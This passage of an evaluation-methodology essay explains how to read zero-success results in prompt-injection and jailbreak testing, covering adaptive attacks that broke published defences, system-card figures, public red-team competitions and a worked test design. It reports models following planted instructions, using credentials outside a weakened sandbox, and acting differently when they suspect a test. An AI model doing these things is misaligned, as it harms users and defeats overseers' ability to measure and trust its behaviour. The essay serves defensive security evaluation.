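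The strongest basis for generalising to untested wordings is a system's design. Suppose the mailbox software lets B send files only to approved addresses, whatever the email asks for. No wording, tested or untested, can then get the file to an unapproved address, so the distribution of attacks no longer matters for this kind of leak. Rahman and Kim recommend such a list where the set of legitimate destinations is closed. A test is still useful for checking that the software enforces the rule and that no other tool gets around it. The drawback is that B can't send a file to a legitimate new contact until someone approves the address.

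## Repeat attacks on published defences: how often a reported zero held

Most published defences rely on test results rather than on a rule as simple as a list of approved addresses, and many of those tests found no successful attacks, or almost none. Other researchers have since attacked some of these defences with stronger methods. Their repeat attacks are the closest thing the field has to follow-up data on null results.

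### Thirteen defences for image classifiers

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences and found that all thirteen did worse than their developers had claimed. The team looked for defences that each illustrated a different idea, and published the results for all their initial choices, including those that held up better.

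Nearly all the original evaluations included adaptive attacks, but developers commonly reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to the new one. The binarization test, published two years later, can catch some attacks that are too weak. Not every defence failed completely. One that Tramèr and colleagues had expected to withstand their attacks still classified 37% of attacked pictures correctly, down from 55%.

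### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences covered a wide range of techniques, and the original reports gave attack success rates near zero for most of them. For each defence, the team used the attack methods they thought most likely to work. These included automated search, an attacking model that learned by trial and error, and a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They gave the attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They also checked the successful attacks by hand.

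| How the defence works | Defences | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Success above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Success of 96% to 100% |
| A separate program that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Success of about 90% or more, except PIGuard (71%) |
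| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, MELON in 95% |

The paper contrasts attack success rates "as low as 1%" for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching under a benchmark's static attacks with rates above 95% under its own attacks. The 1% figure is for Spotlighting on a single model, which its developers had already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same static attack succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting and 21% against Prompt Sandwiching, so neither defence had a near-zero result on that model.

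The 100% success rate for human attackers reflects many attempts by a crowd. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attacked, at least one person succeeded in each one, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 had a 75% success rate. Between 0.0% and 44% of single submissions succeeded, depending on the model and defence.

### What happened to the zeros

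Nasr and colleagues also published results for four models, tested without a defence and with each of seven defences, on about 80 scenarios from the *AgentDojo* benchmark. The benchmark's static attack scored zero on 12 of these 32 combinations. The adaptive search succeeded in 47% to 89% of scenarios on those 12, so none of the zeros held.

The static attack's zeros were slightly informative, since adaptive success averaged 69% where the static attack had scored zero and 93% where it had not. But eight of the twelve zeros came from GPT-5 Mini, where the static attack failed with every defence and also with no defence, so those eight are not evidence that any of the defences worked.

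For 0 of 80, the exact upper bound is 3.7%. The adaptive rate for undefended GPT-5 Mini was 75%. The two results are compatible because they use different trial units. The static test made one attempt per scenario, while the search could make up to 800 and counted a scenario as broken if any of them worked. A constant 0.17% chance of success per attempt, well inside the bound, would give a 75% chance of at least one success in 800 independent attempts.

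Repetition at a constant success rate doesn't fit the details, though. A typical scenario among those that broke would have taken about 270 attempts, but the actual median was 58. Either the search learned from its failures or some scenarios were much easier than others, and probably both are true.

### New attacks on tasks held back for the test

A smaller government test, reported in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), avoided most of this difficulty. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, ran *AgentDojo* on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting the benchmark's attacks. With colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, they developed new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in one simulated workplace, then measured how often the attacks succeeded on tasks they had held back.

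The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's three other environments, which the attackers had not used for development. The attackers finished searching for attacks before measuring the success rate, so repeated attempts on the test tasks cannot explain the 81%. Because the starting rate was 11%, this is a follow-up to a reassuring result but not strictly to a null one.

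CAISI also found that retrying attacks raised their average success rate across five malicious tasks from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The average was still well below 100%, so attacks on some tasks must have failed almost every time.

### Repeats in 2026

By 2026, static benchmarks often recorded no successful attacks even on models with no defence. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), no attack succeeded on a selection of existing benchmark cases, whether or not the model had a defence. The researchers then generated new cases from a taxonomy of injections, and 17.5% of those succeeded against the same undefended model.

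In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested web-browsing agents with injections taken mostly from live websites. The unchanged injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks. After a program revised them in response to each agent's behaviour, the success rate averaged 79% across agents and reached 95% for the most vulnerable.

Other repeats found smaller gaps. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises a study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past each of the eight defences tested more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the success rate of the most effective attack on each defence of a small Qwen model. The average across defences rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Attacks described as "adaptive" evidently vary widely in strength.

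Google DeepMind researchers measured how much that strength matters in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). They had teams of AI agents search for injections in 100 simulated scenarios and share notes as they went. When three weaker Gemini models were used as attackers, with 150 queries per scenario, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100. As a positive control, the same three attackers succeeded in 83 to 89 scenarios against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash.

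The zeros still did not hold. Gemini 4 Argon broke 13 of the 100 scenarios with the same 150 queries, and 34 with up to 320. One of the weaker attackers broke 8 once it could read the target's written reasoning. The exact upper bound for 0 of 100 is 3%, but it applies only to attackers with the same strength and access as those that scored zero. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's protections outside the model and counted any unrelated action as a success, harmful or not, so the 34% is not a rate of harm to users.

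### Defences that held

A few defences came through their repeats, though each result has a weakness.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets in a chat model's instructions and let an adaptive attacker try to extract them, with ten attacks per round. After 25 rounds, none of the defended versions had leaked all three secrets. Five defences then broke between rounds 39 and 277. Four of these were extra instructions to the model, and one screened incoming messages. Versions with an output filter, which blocks any reply containing text from the hidden instructions, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, whether the filter was used alone or with other defences.

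That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scorer searched for the same exact strings as the filter and so could hardly have recorded a leak that the filter had let through. With the filter removed and all the other defences combined, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the highest leak score was 0.10, when a single secret would have scored 0.30. These results are milder than the paper's statement that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells tools for checking such defences.

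Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks each action an agent proposes against a set of permissions. A standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack written specifically to fool Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The defence held, but the second attack may have done worse than the standard one simply because it was a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect this, since disguising the instruction probably also made the agent less likely to obey it. They did not run the second attack on the undefended agent, which would have shown whether it was weak. One of the three environments could not contribute to the comparison because the attack success rate there was 0% even without a defence. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed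 under the standard attack from 45% to 27%.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) separates two kinds of protection within one system. The first is a boundary outside the model that determines which actions have authority. No adaptive attacker got past it, even with full knowledge of the system. The second depends on the model's handling of text, and the share of injections it stopped fell from 94% to 87%.

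### Two stacks with the same zero

In *The Same Zero* (October 2026), Yin asks what distinguishes a zero of the first kind from one of the second. The study compares two stacks of two defences each on an agent that reads outside material and can transfer money, send email, delete files or post comments.

The first stack limits what the agent can do. A confirmation gate blocks any risky action unless the platform has recorded the user's approval, and a second check restricts the action's details, such as who can receive a payment. The other stack uses popular, low-effort measures, including an instruction to the model to ignore commands in outside material and a filter that removes suspicious keywords.

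Yin ran 12 versions of an attack in each of 30 scenarios. Without a defence, 33% of the 360 runs succeeded, and none did with either of two defence stacks. The agent finished all 20 harmless tasks with the first stack and none with the second (95% Wilson intervals 84% to 100% and 0% to 16%). The second stack could therefore have stopped every attack through over-blocking alone.

In the logs for the first stack, the model proposed the risky action in about half of the attacked runs, and the software refused it every time. Under the second, the model proposed the action in 23% of runs but usually left essential details blank, so nothing happened. The first zero therefore holds even when the attack fools the model. The second depends on the model leaving those details blank, and another model, or the same model under a better attack, might fill them in.

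Both stacks stayed at zero when an attacker rewrote failed attacks over three rounds, even though the attacker knew the instructions and the keyword list. Yin then tested each defence separately with a seven-round escalation, again in 30 scenarios.

| Defence | Stack | Static attacks | After seven rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation gate | First | 0% | 0% |
| Check on action details | First | 7% | 30% |
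| Instructions to the model | Second | 0% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | Second | 20% | 83% |

Escalating the attacks exposed weaknesses in two of the defences, but no attack succeeded against the other two, the gate and the protective instructions. By the end, attackers were still getting the model to propose the risky action in 83% of cases behind the gate and in 37% under the instructions. Yin tried specifically to break the instructions and failed, but predicts, so far without confirmation, that a stronger attacker would succeed. With 30 scenarios, the exact upper bound on the attack success rate is 9.5% for either defence.

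Neither stack's zero held on *AgentDojo*'s banking tasks. In 576 runs each, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against the first stack and 1.9% against the second, compared with 4.3% without a defence. The difference between the stacks is not quite significant (p = 0.056). The order of usefulness reversed, as the first stack completed 80% of tasks and the second 88%, so the result of 20 against 0 is specific to Yin's own test environment.

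All three successful attacks on the first stack changed a password. The gate checked who would receive something, and a password change has no recipient, so the gate let it through. Yin also found that the gate looked for a field called "recipient" while the benchmark's email tool used "recipients", so it never checked emails. A zero enforced by design thus depends on listing every tool and field correctly. In the three other *AgentDojo* environments, the first stack was not significantly better than having no defence.

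One person wrote the study, built the defences and the main test environment, and devised the classification that predicts which defences should win. Some detailed logs from the banking runs were lost, and the benchmark's official scorer missed 11 successful attacks. The distinction between the two zeros doesn't depend much on these numbers, because it follows from where the refusal takes place.

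### What the next reported zero is worth

The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked were not a random sample. If they had been, the exact method would put the share of published defences that such attackers can break at 78% or more. The researchers left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack was "guaranteed to fail" in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that these designs suit only a limited set of tasks. The omission is reasonable for a study of attacks, but it removes the defences most likely to have held. Repeat attacks that break nothing are probably also harder to publish.

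Repeat attacks with almost unlimited effort also test something different from the original evaluation. A developer who reports that a known set of injections no longer works may be right, even if 800 tailored attempts would succeed. Which result matters more depends on who can practise against the system. Anyone can buy access to a public assistant and refine an injection on their own account before planting it, so limiting failed attempts against the victim gives little protection. Tailored attacks are less likely against an internal system that outsiders cannot query.

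Nasr and colleagues take the strict view that success on static tests gives "only a false sense of security". They argue that testing can at best fail to show that a defence is broken, and that testers should try as hard as possible to break it. The reply is that a zero on a static test is valid evidence about a specified population of attacks. The collection by Chen and colleagues is the best case for this, since the operator of a browsing agent can learn something useful about injections already on the web from a low success rate there. But its pages were found using a detector and a list of suspicious phrases, so it lacks injections that neither recognised.

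Both sides can be right, because the reply concerns known attacks and the strict view concerns robustness. The 32 combinations give a rough estimate of how little a static zero adds to the evidence for robustness. The adaptive search broke every one of them in at least 47% of scenarios. Suppose a reader is initially 90% sure that a new defence is breakable in this sense, and suppose also that an unbreakable one would always score zero on the static attack. On the three models other than GPT-5 Mini, 4 of the 24 breakable combinations scored zero, so a zero would lower the reader's confidence from 90% to 60%. On GPT-5 Mini, all eight scored zero, so a zero would leave it at 90%. The cases are few and closely related, but the static zeros on undefended models in 2026 suggest that current systems are more like GPT-5 Mini.

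A starting figure of 90% is defensible for defences that rely on a model or detector to recognise an attack, since nearly all the broken defences relied on this. The same evidence does not support that figure for defences enforced outside the model. Researchers have repeated few tests of those defences, often ones they designed themselves, and the failures Yin found were gaps in what the rules covered. For such a defence, checking the rules against a list of every tool the agent can use may reveal more than running another thousand attacks.

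## Developers' reports and public competitions: how zeros are reported in practice

AI developers usually attack a new model themselves before releasing it. They publish the results in a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 cards contain several zeros and enough detail to work out what most of them count.

### Zero out of what?

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described tests with Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. In a coding environment, Shade's prompt injections never succeeded, even with 200 attempts at each goal. In a graphical interface, where the model reads the screen, clicks and types, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without added safeguards, and Shade achieved 78.6% of its goals within 200 attempts.

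In the 200-attempt figures, each goal is one trial, which counts as a success if any of the attempts works. The card gives only percentages, but every coding figure is a multiple of 1/40 and every graphical figure is a multiple of 1/14. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports the same numbers of scenarios, 40 and 14. The coding zero is therefore probably 0 of 40 goals. That puts the upper bound on the success rate for similar goals at 7.2%, even though Shade made about 8,000 attempts.

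Both the interface and the attacker changed between the 0% and 78.6% results, but VentureBeat presented the gap as the effect of moving the same attack to a graphical interface. An earlier version of Shade had also scored 0% in the graphical interface against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which means reasoning at length before acting. The model's predecessor, Opus 4.5, had the same score, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. That version scored 78.6% against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking on.

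The best-known zero is in the July card: no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts in each, when a set of safeguards called auto mode was on. Auto mode checks incoming material for planted instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. The upper bound on the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed is 2.3%. This bound is based on scenarios because the ten attempts in each are not independent. Using all 1,290 attempts would give 0.23%.

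This test had better controls than most. Anthropic chose scenarios in which the model always saw the attack, and a program checked whether each attack had worked. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 scenarios with extended thinking and 15 without it. Against the older Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, they succeeded in 81 scenarios, and auto mode reduced that to 1. The attacks were therefore strong enough to test the safeguards.

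These controls also show that auto mode accounts for most of the result. Mythos 5, another Claude model, was vulnerable in 71 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, therefore credits the wrong component. The zero also doesn't apply to every user of Claude Cowork, the product tested. Cowork still checks incoming material when auto mode is off, but Anthropic did not test that setting. The browser results also omit how much legitimate work the agent completed, so over-blocking could explain part of the zero.

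### When another model answers

According to Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a classifier flags a request as a possible cybersecurity risk. In a coding test with a newer, stronger Shade, 57% of attempts succeeded, but all the successes came from responses by Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

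The exact upper bound for 0 of 2,826 is 0.11%, but the classifier decided which requests Fable 5.1 answered. It may have diverted the attacks most likely to work, so the bound is weak evidence of how Fable 5.1 would have handled them. The requests also came from between 15 and 40 scenarios, assuming one request per attempt and 200 attempts per scenario. If all attempts in a scenario would have the same outcome, the bound is between 7.2% and 18%. Users of the product are exposed to both models, so the more relevant figure for them is 57%, or 12.8% with Anthropic's added check on incoming material.

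| Card | Test | One trial | Result | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Coding | A goal, with 200 attempts | Probably 0 of 40 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, July | Browser with auto mode | A scenario, with 10 attempts | 0 of 129 | 2.3% |
| Fable 5.1, September | Browser with auto mode | A scenario, with 10 attempts | 0 of 110 | 2.7% |
| Fable 5.1, September | Coding, answered by Fable 5.1 itself | A request | 0 of 2,826 | 0.11% |

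Anthropic described the browser test as adaptive in July. In September it said that testers had developed the attacks on Opus 4.7 and then applied them to the newer models. The 0 of 110 is therefore a null result for replayed attacks, and an attacker who could study auto mode's responses might do better.

The September card also shows how quickly a low figure can become outdated. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, the older Shade succeeded in 2.68% of coding attempts and the stronger one in 90.93%, on the same 40 scenarios. Both figures include requests that Opus 4.8 answered, but Anthropic confirms that some attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself. The company considers the new test much harsher than real conditions because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the test scenarios.

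Summaries can hide such detail. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises the earlier Fable 5 card for reporting weaker protection against prompt injection under a reassuring headline, and finds similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. In its own summary of that card, Anthropic highlights Mythos 5's record-low score on an external injection benchmark.

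### Missing counts and missing margins

Readers of earlier disclosures could rarely make calculations like these. Kaur reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. The documents gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for only one yes-or-no harm rate. None reported how strongly the outcomes of related prompts were correlated.

The one endpoint is presumably the Claude 2 result of 4 prompts in 328. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. But each of the four flagged prompts drew between one and five harmful responses out of five, and Anthropic mentioned that one of them drew harmful responses about half the time. The total is therefore between 5 and 18 of 1,640 responses, or 0.3% to 1.1%.

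The 2026 cards are a clear improvement, because many of their tables give the share of successful attempts alongside the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded. But they still treat zeros inconsistently. In a test with 300 harmful requests about elections, the September card gives Mythos 5.1 a harmless rate of 99.67% ± 0.66%, a range that extends above 100%. Models with a perfect score get 100% and no margin at all. This is what the textbook interval produces near zero failures. By the exact method, one failure in 300 has an upper bound of 1.6%, and no failures in 300 has an upper bound of 1.0%. (These were plain requests, not attacks.)

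Rounding can also create an apparent zero. The September card reports a 0.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts for Fable 5.1 in tool use on the external benchmark. A rate reported as 0.0% could be as high as 0.05%, so only a count would show whether every attack failed.

### Why fifteen attempts do less than the formula predicts

Gray Swan built the external benchmark with government institutes and other developers, using attacks submitted to its public competitions. The version in the July card had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on many models. The attack success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. For 15 independent attempts at 0.2% each, the repeated-attempts formula gives 3.0%. The observed 2.0% is close to that, but other results in the cards are much further from the formula.

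| Target and test, without added safeguards | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, external benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, external benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 3.7% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

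(Gray Swan tested GPT-5.6 Sol through its public interface, which may include safeguards.)

The main reason, as with the repeated requests to Llama 2 7B, is that success rates differ, in this case between scenarios. The reported figure is calculated by finding each scenario's chance of at least one success in k attempts, then averaging those chances over all scenarios. The formula in the table averages the success rates first and then applies the exponent. Because (1 − p)ᵏ is a convex function of p, averaging the rates first can never give a lower answer, and the gap grows as the scenarios' success rates become more unequal.

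In the extreme case, Opus 5 in the graphical interface, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all of them in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%, which gives ten independent attempts a 54% chance of at least one success. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. The average of 0.54% therefore describes neither the one vulnerable scenario nor the other 13. For Opus 4.6, the 78.6% means that at least one attempt succeeded in 11 scenarios and all 200 attempts failed in each of the other 3.

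An attacker that learns from its failures raises the reported figure instead, so the scenarios may differ by even more than these gaps.

The benchmark also changes. By September, Gray Swan had expanded it to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts had risen from 2.0% to 4.8%. The tests now sent some requests to older models, so the larger set of attacks may not explain the whole rise.

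### A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak

Some developers report a null result with the hours of testing instead of the number of attempts. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Anthropic had tested the safeguards with internal attacks and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report.

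A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past a system's safeguards on nearly any request, a much stricter standard than for an ordinary jailbreak. Franco's confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5 succeeded on a few percent of harmful requests, so they do not contradict Anthropic's statement. A bypass announced after release would refute the statement only if the method worked on nearly any request, and such disputes are hard to settle unless the developer published its criterion in advance.

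Hours can support an upper bound if discoveries occur independently and at a constant rate. Let λ be the expected number of discoveries per hour. The chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), and setting this to 5% gives

λ = −ln 0.05 / T ≈ 3/T

This is the rule of three with hours in place of attempts. For 1,000 hours, the bound is 0.3% per hour, or an average of one discovery every 334 hours. At that rate, attackers would have an even chance of finding a universal jailbreak in 231 hours of combined effort, and a hundred hobbyists spending ten hours each would have a 95% chance.

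The constant rate is hard to defend, though. If a universal jailbreak exists but takes a skilled person 60 hours to build, one person working for 1,000 hours would almost certainly find it, but a hundred testers working separately for ten hours each would never find it, even though their hours also total 1,000. An alternative, based on Kaur's rule that a campaign is one trial, is to count people or teams instead of hours. If 25 people had each worked for 40 hours, the result would be 0 of 25 campaigns, and the upper bound on the chance that another campaign of the same length and skill would succeed would be 11%.

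Anthropic also said it had been improving the safeguards over the previous few months. Any hours spent testing an earlier version provide weaker evidence about the released one, though they probably still provide some if the later changes only made the safeguards stricter.

A positive control would make the testing hours easier to interpret. If the same testers needed 50 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak in a deliberately weakened version, 1,000 hours without finding one in the released version would be strong evidence that it was harder to break. Reporting the number of testers, their hours and their best partial results would also help.

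### Sixty-two thousand successes in 1.8 million attempts

In public competitions, successful attacks can look rare even when every target is vulnerable. Gray Swan (2025) ran one with the UK AI Security Institute from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Thousands of people tried to make 22 anonymous models misbehave in 44 specified ways, such as leaking secrets or using tools for forbidden actions. Some attacks came directly from the user, and others were prompt injections. The prizes totalled $171,800.

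Each chat counted as one trial. Adding up the published table gives 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 chats, or 3.5%. Success rates ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. Yet participants broke every model many times on each of the 44 behaviours.

A team that drew 50 of these chats at random for the most resistant model would have had a 48% chance of seeing no successful attacks. It would have needed 203 chats for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. So a result like the mailbox team's 0 of 50 would be unsurprising even for a model that skilled attackers have already broken in dozens of ways.

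The top five participants each achieved 924 unique breaks. If a unique break means one behaviour on one model, that equals all 44 behaviours on 21 of the 22 models. A skilled attacker with a month to work was close to certain to succeed, even though the success rate per chat was only 3.5%.

The rates are a less reliable guide to which model is safest. Participants chose how to spend their time, and two models were added late, one of which received only 13,958 chats. A participant who tries twenty quick ideas before finding one that works also lowers the success rate, even though the model is no safer.

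Attacks from Gray Swan's competition platform also became a benchmark. In February 2026, an attacker using them still had a 21.7% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. By July, Anthropic had stopped using the benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. A zero success rate for those attacks today would mostly show that a model withstands attacks its developer has had plenty of time to study.

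### Models that suspect a test

More attempts do not help if the target behaves well only because it suspects a test. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic said this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

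The institute's figure comes from alignment tests, which examine what a model does of its own accord, and attack tests may arouse more suspicion or less. But a figure that high in an attack test could make a zero misleading. Suppose Model B suspected a test in 48 of the mailbox team's 50 runs and never follows planted instructions when it is suspicious. Only the other two runs would then be evidence of how it behaves when it believes the mail is real, and the upper bound for 0 of 2 is 78%.

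Real improvements are also hard to recognise when a model may suspect it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 was tested in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping a deliberately weakened sandbox. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox 3.1% of the time, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The drop could reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both. Anthropic therefore also relies on evidence from training, internal use, external testing and the model's internal workings.

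Researchers can test whether a model's suspicion that it is being evaluated affects its behaviour by suppressing that suspicion. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes an experiment from that model's card in which Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from the developer using it, while most other results changed little. This may mean that the model would behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, noticing that a request is contrived may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same caution would protect real users.

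Both readings apply to prompt injection. An email that tells an assistant to forward a confidential file is suspicious whether it comes from a tester or a criminal. B's resistance should carry over to real mail if it refuses because the instruction looks planted, but may disappear in use if it refuses because the mailbox looks artificial.

Reading a model's reasoning for signs of suspicion is not enough to tell whether it knew it was being tested. In the July card, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 voiced suspicion less often than three other recent Claude models, and that it could not identify why. But its analysis of the model's internal workings found cases in which Opus 5 was aware of being graded and did not mention it. A transcript with no mention of a test is therefore itself a kind of null result, and reading transcripts misses an unknown share of cases. Developers could repeat some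 of their attacks with the model's awareness of testing suppressed, but outside testers usually lack the access to do so.

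## A worked example: designing, analysing and wording a null result

This section uses the mailbox test to show how a team gets from a plan to a sentence it could publish. All counts for the first test and the redesigned one are fictional, and the percentages are calculated from them.

### What the first 50 runs support

The team ran five wordings ten times each on Model B and saw no leak. It had no control arms and never checked its scoring program. It can still rescue part of the result by reading all 50 transcripts and the mail logs. If every email arrived and no transcript contains a leak, the team can write:

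> Five prompt injections written for Model A, each run ten times in one simulated mailbox, never caused Model B to forward a dummy file to an outside address. Their average success rate on Model B is at most 5.8% (one-sided 95% exact bound, treating repeated runs as independent).

The team cannot write that fewer than 6% of prompt injections work on B. Even the 45% bound for a wider population assumes a random sample, but they chose these five wordings because they worked on A.

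### Choosing the claim and the tolerable rate

Suppose the team wants to publish the claim that B rarely follows injections of this kind. Before the team can design a test, it has to define "this kind" and "rarely".

To test the kind as a whole, it assembles a pool of 2,000 wordings from public collections, human writers and a language model. It leaves out the five old wordings because it already knows they fail on B. It will randomly draw wordings from the pool and randomly pair each with one of ten ordinary user tasks. Random draws represent the pool as a whole, even if many of its wordings are near-copies of one another.

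"Rarely" should be defined as a number based on the consequences of a leak rather than the testing budget. If the company that runs the mailbox expects about 30 planted emails a year to reach the assistant and would accept one leak a year on average, the largest tolerable leak rate is about 3% per planted email.

Supporting a claim that B is safer than its predecessor would take far more prompts. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, which are enough to bound one model's rate at 1%, the chance of detecting that improvement is only 22.6%.

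### The plan

The team writes down its decisions and publishes them with a date before the first run.

| Decision | What the plan says |
|---|---|
| Trial unit | One wording, run twice. It counts as a success if B sends the file outside in either run |
| Tolerable rate | 3% of the pool |
| Sample | 220 wordings |
| Arms | Attack emails and matching harmless emails, each on B and on A, with two runs per email (1,760 runs in all) |
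| Scoring | A program checks outgoing mail, and two people who do not know the arm read every transcript it flags |
| Check on the scorer | 60 rehearsals in which the user asks B to send the file outside |
| Conditions for the claim | Upper limit below 3%, A leaks on at least half of the wordings, and B completes at least 80% of user tasks |
| Stopping | All runs finish, and the team adds none |
| Exclusions | Only runs in which the logs show that the email never reached the model. The team repeats these once and counts any that fail again as successes |

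Each wording is run twice but counted once, so there is no need to guess how strongly the two runs are correlated. The resulting bound applies to the share of wordings that work at least once in two tries, which can't be lower than the success rate of a single try. More repeats would be a poor use of the 440 runs. At five runs per wording, they would cover only 88 wordings, and a test with no successes would give a bound of 3.3%, which is above the tolerable rate.

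The team calculates the sample size from the tolerable rate. It reserves half of its 5% error allowance for uncertainty about the scorer, which leaves 2.5% for the attack count. With a perfect scorer, 122 wordings without a success would be enough. If the scorer might catch only 85% of leaks, the team needs 143. With 217 wordings, the team could still make its claim after one success, and it rounds this up to 220. If the true rate is 0.3%, B passes about 86% of the time under this plan, compared with 65% under the plan with 143 wordings and no successes allowed.

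The harmless emails on A show whether A leaks because of the attack or because it forwards files too freely. The rehearsals show that B can send the file and that the program detects it when B does.

Kaur recommends registering the harm categories, the rates the test should detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria before anyone decides on deployment. Outsiders can then check the final claim against this record. Without it, a team could get a result of 1.9% and then claim that its limit had always been 2%. Registration does not make a weak attack stronger, though, or ensure that the plan is good.

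### Why the team cannot add runs after a success

A simpler test could aim to show that the success rate is below 5%. The team could plan 59 attempts and allow no successes, 93 and allow at most one, 124 and allow at most two, or 153 and allow at most three. If the team chooses one of these plans in advance, a system whose true success rate is 5% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

A team that starts with 59 attempts and moves to the next plan whenever it sees too many successes gets several chances to pass. For a system with a success rate of exactly 5%, one extension raises the chance of wrongly passing it to 7.5%, and three extensions raise it to 10.6%. With no limit on extensions, the system would eventually pass. After three extensions, the report might show 3 successes in 153 attempts and a correctly calculated bound, with no sign that the error rate had doubled.

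Stopping early because too many attacks have succeeded does not have this problem, since it can only prevent a pass. But it would leave the mailbox team with an incomplete comparison between arms.

Sequential methods let testers check results as they come in, because the design accounts for those checks in advance. Drug trials often use group-sequential designs, which schedule a few interim analyses and divide the 5% error allowance among them. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets testers check after every attempt. The mailbox team would keep a running likelihood ratio comparing a success rate of 3% with one of 0.3%. Each failed wording multiplies the ratio by 0.97/0.997, or about 0.973, and each success multiplies it by 10. If the team claims a rate below 3% only once the ratio has fallen to 0.05, the chance of a false claim is at most 5%, however often it checks.

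With no successes, this test ends after 110 wordings. A fixed plan with the same 5% allowance would need 99, so being able to check the results during the test requires 11 extra wordings. Each success adds about 84. For automated runs that cost a few cents, the team may as well fix the number in advance. A sequential test is more attractive when each trial takes a skilled attacker a week, because a clear result can end the test several weeks early.

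### When every control behaves as planned

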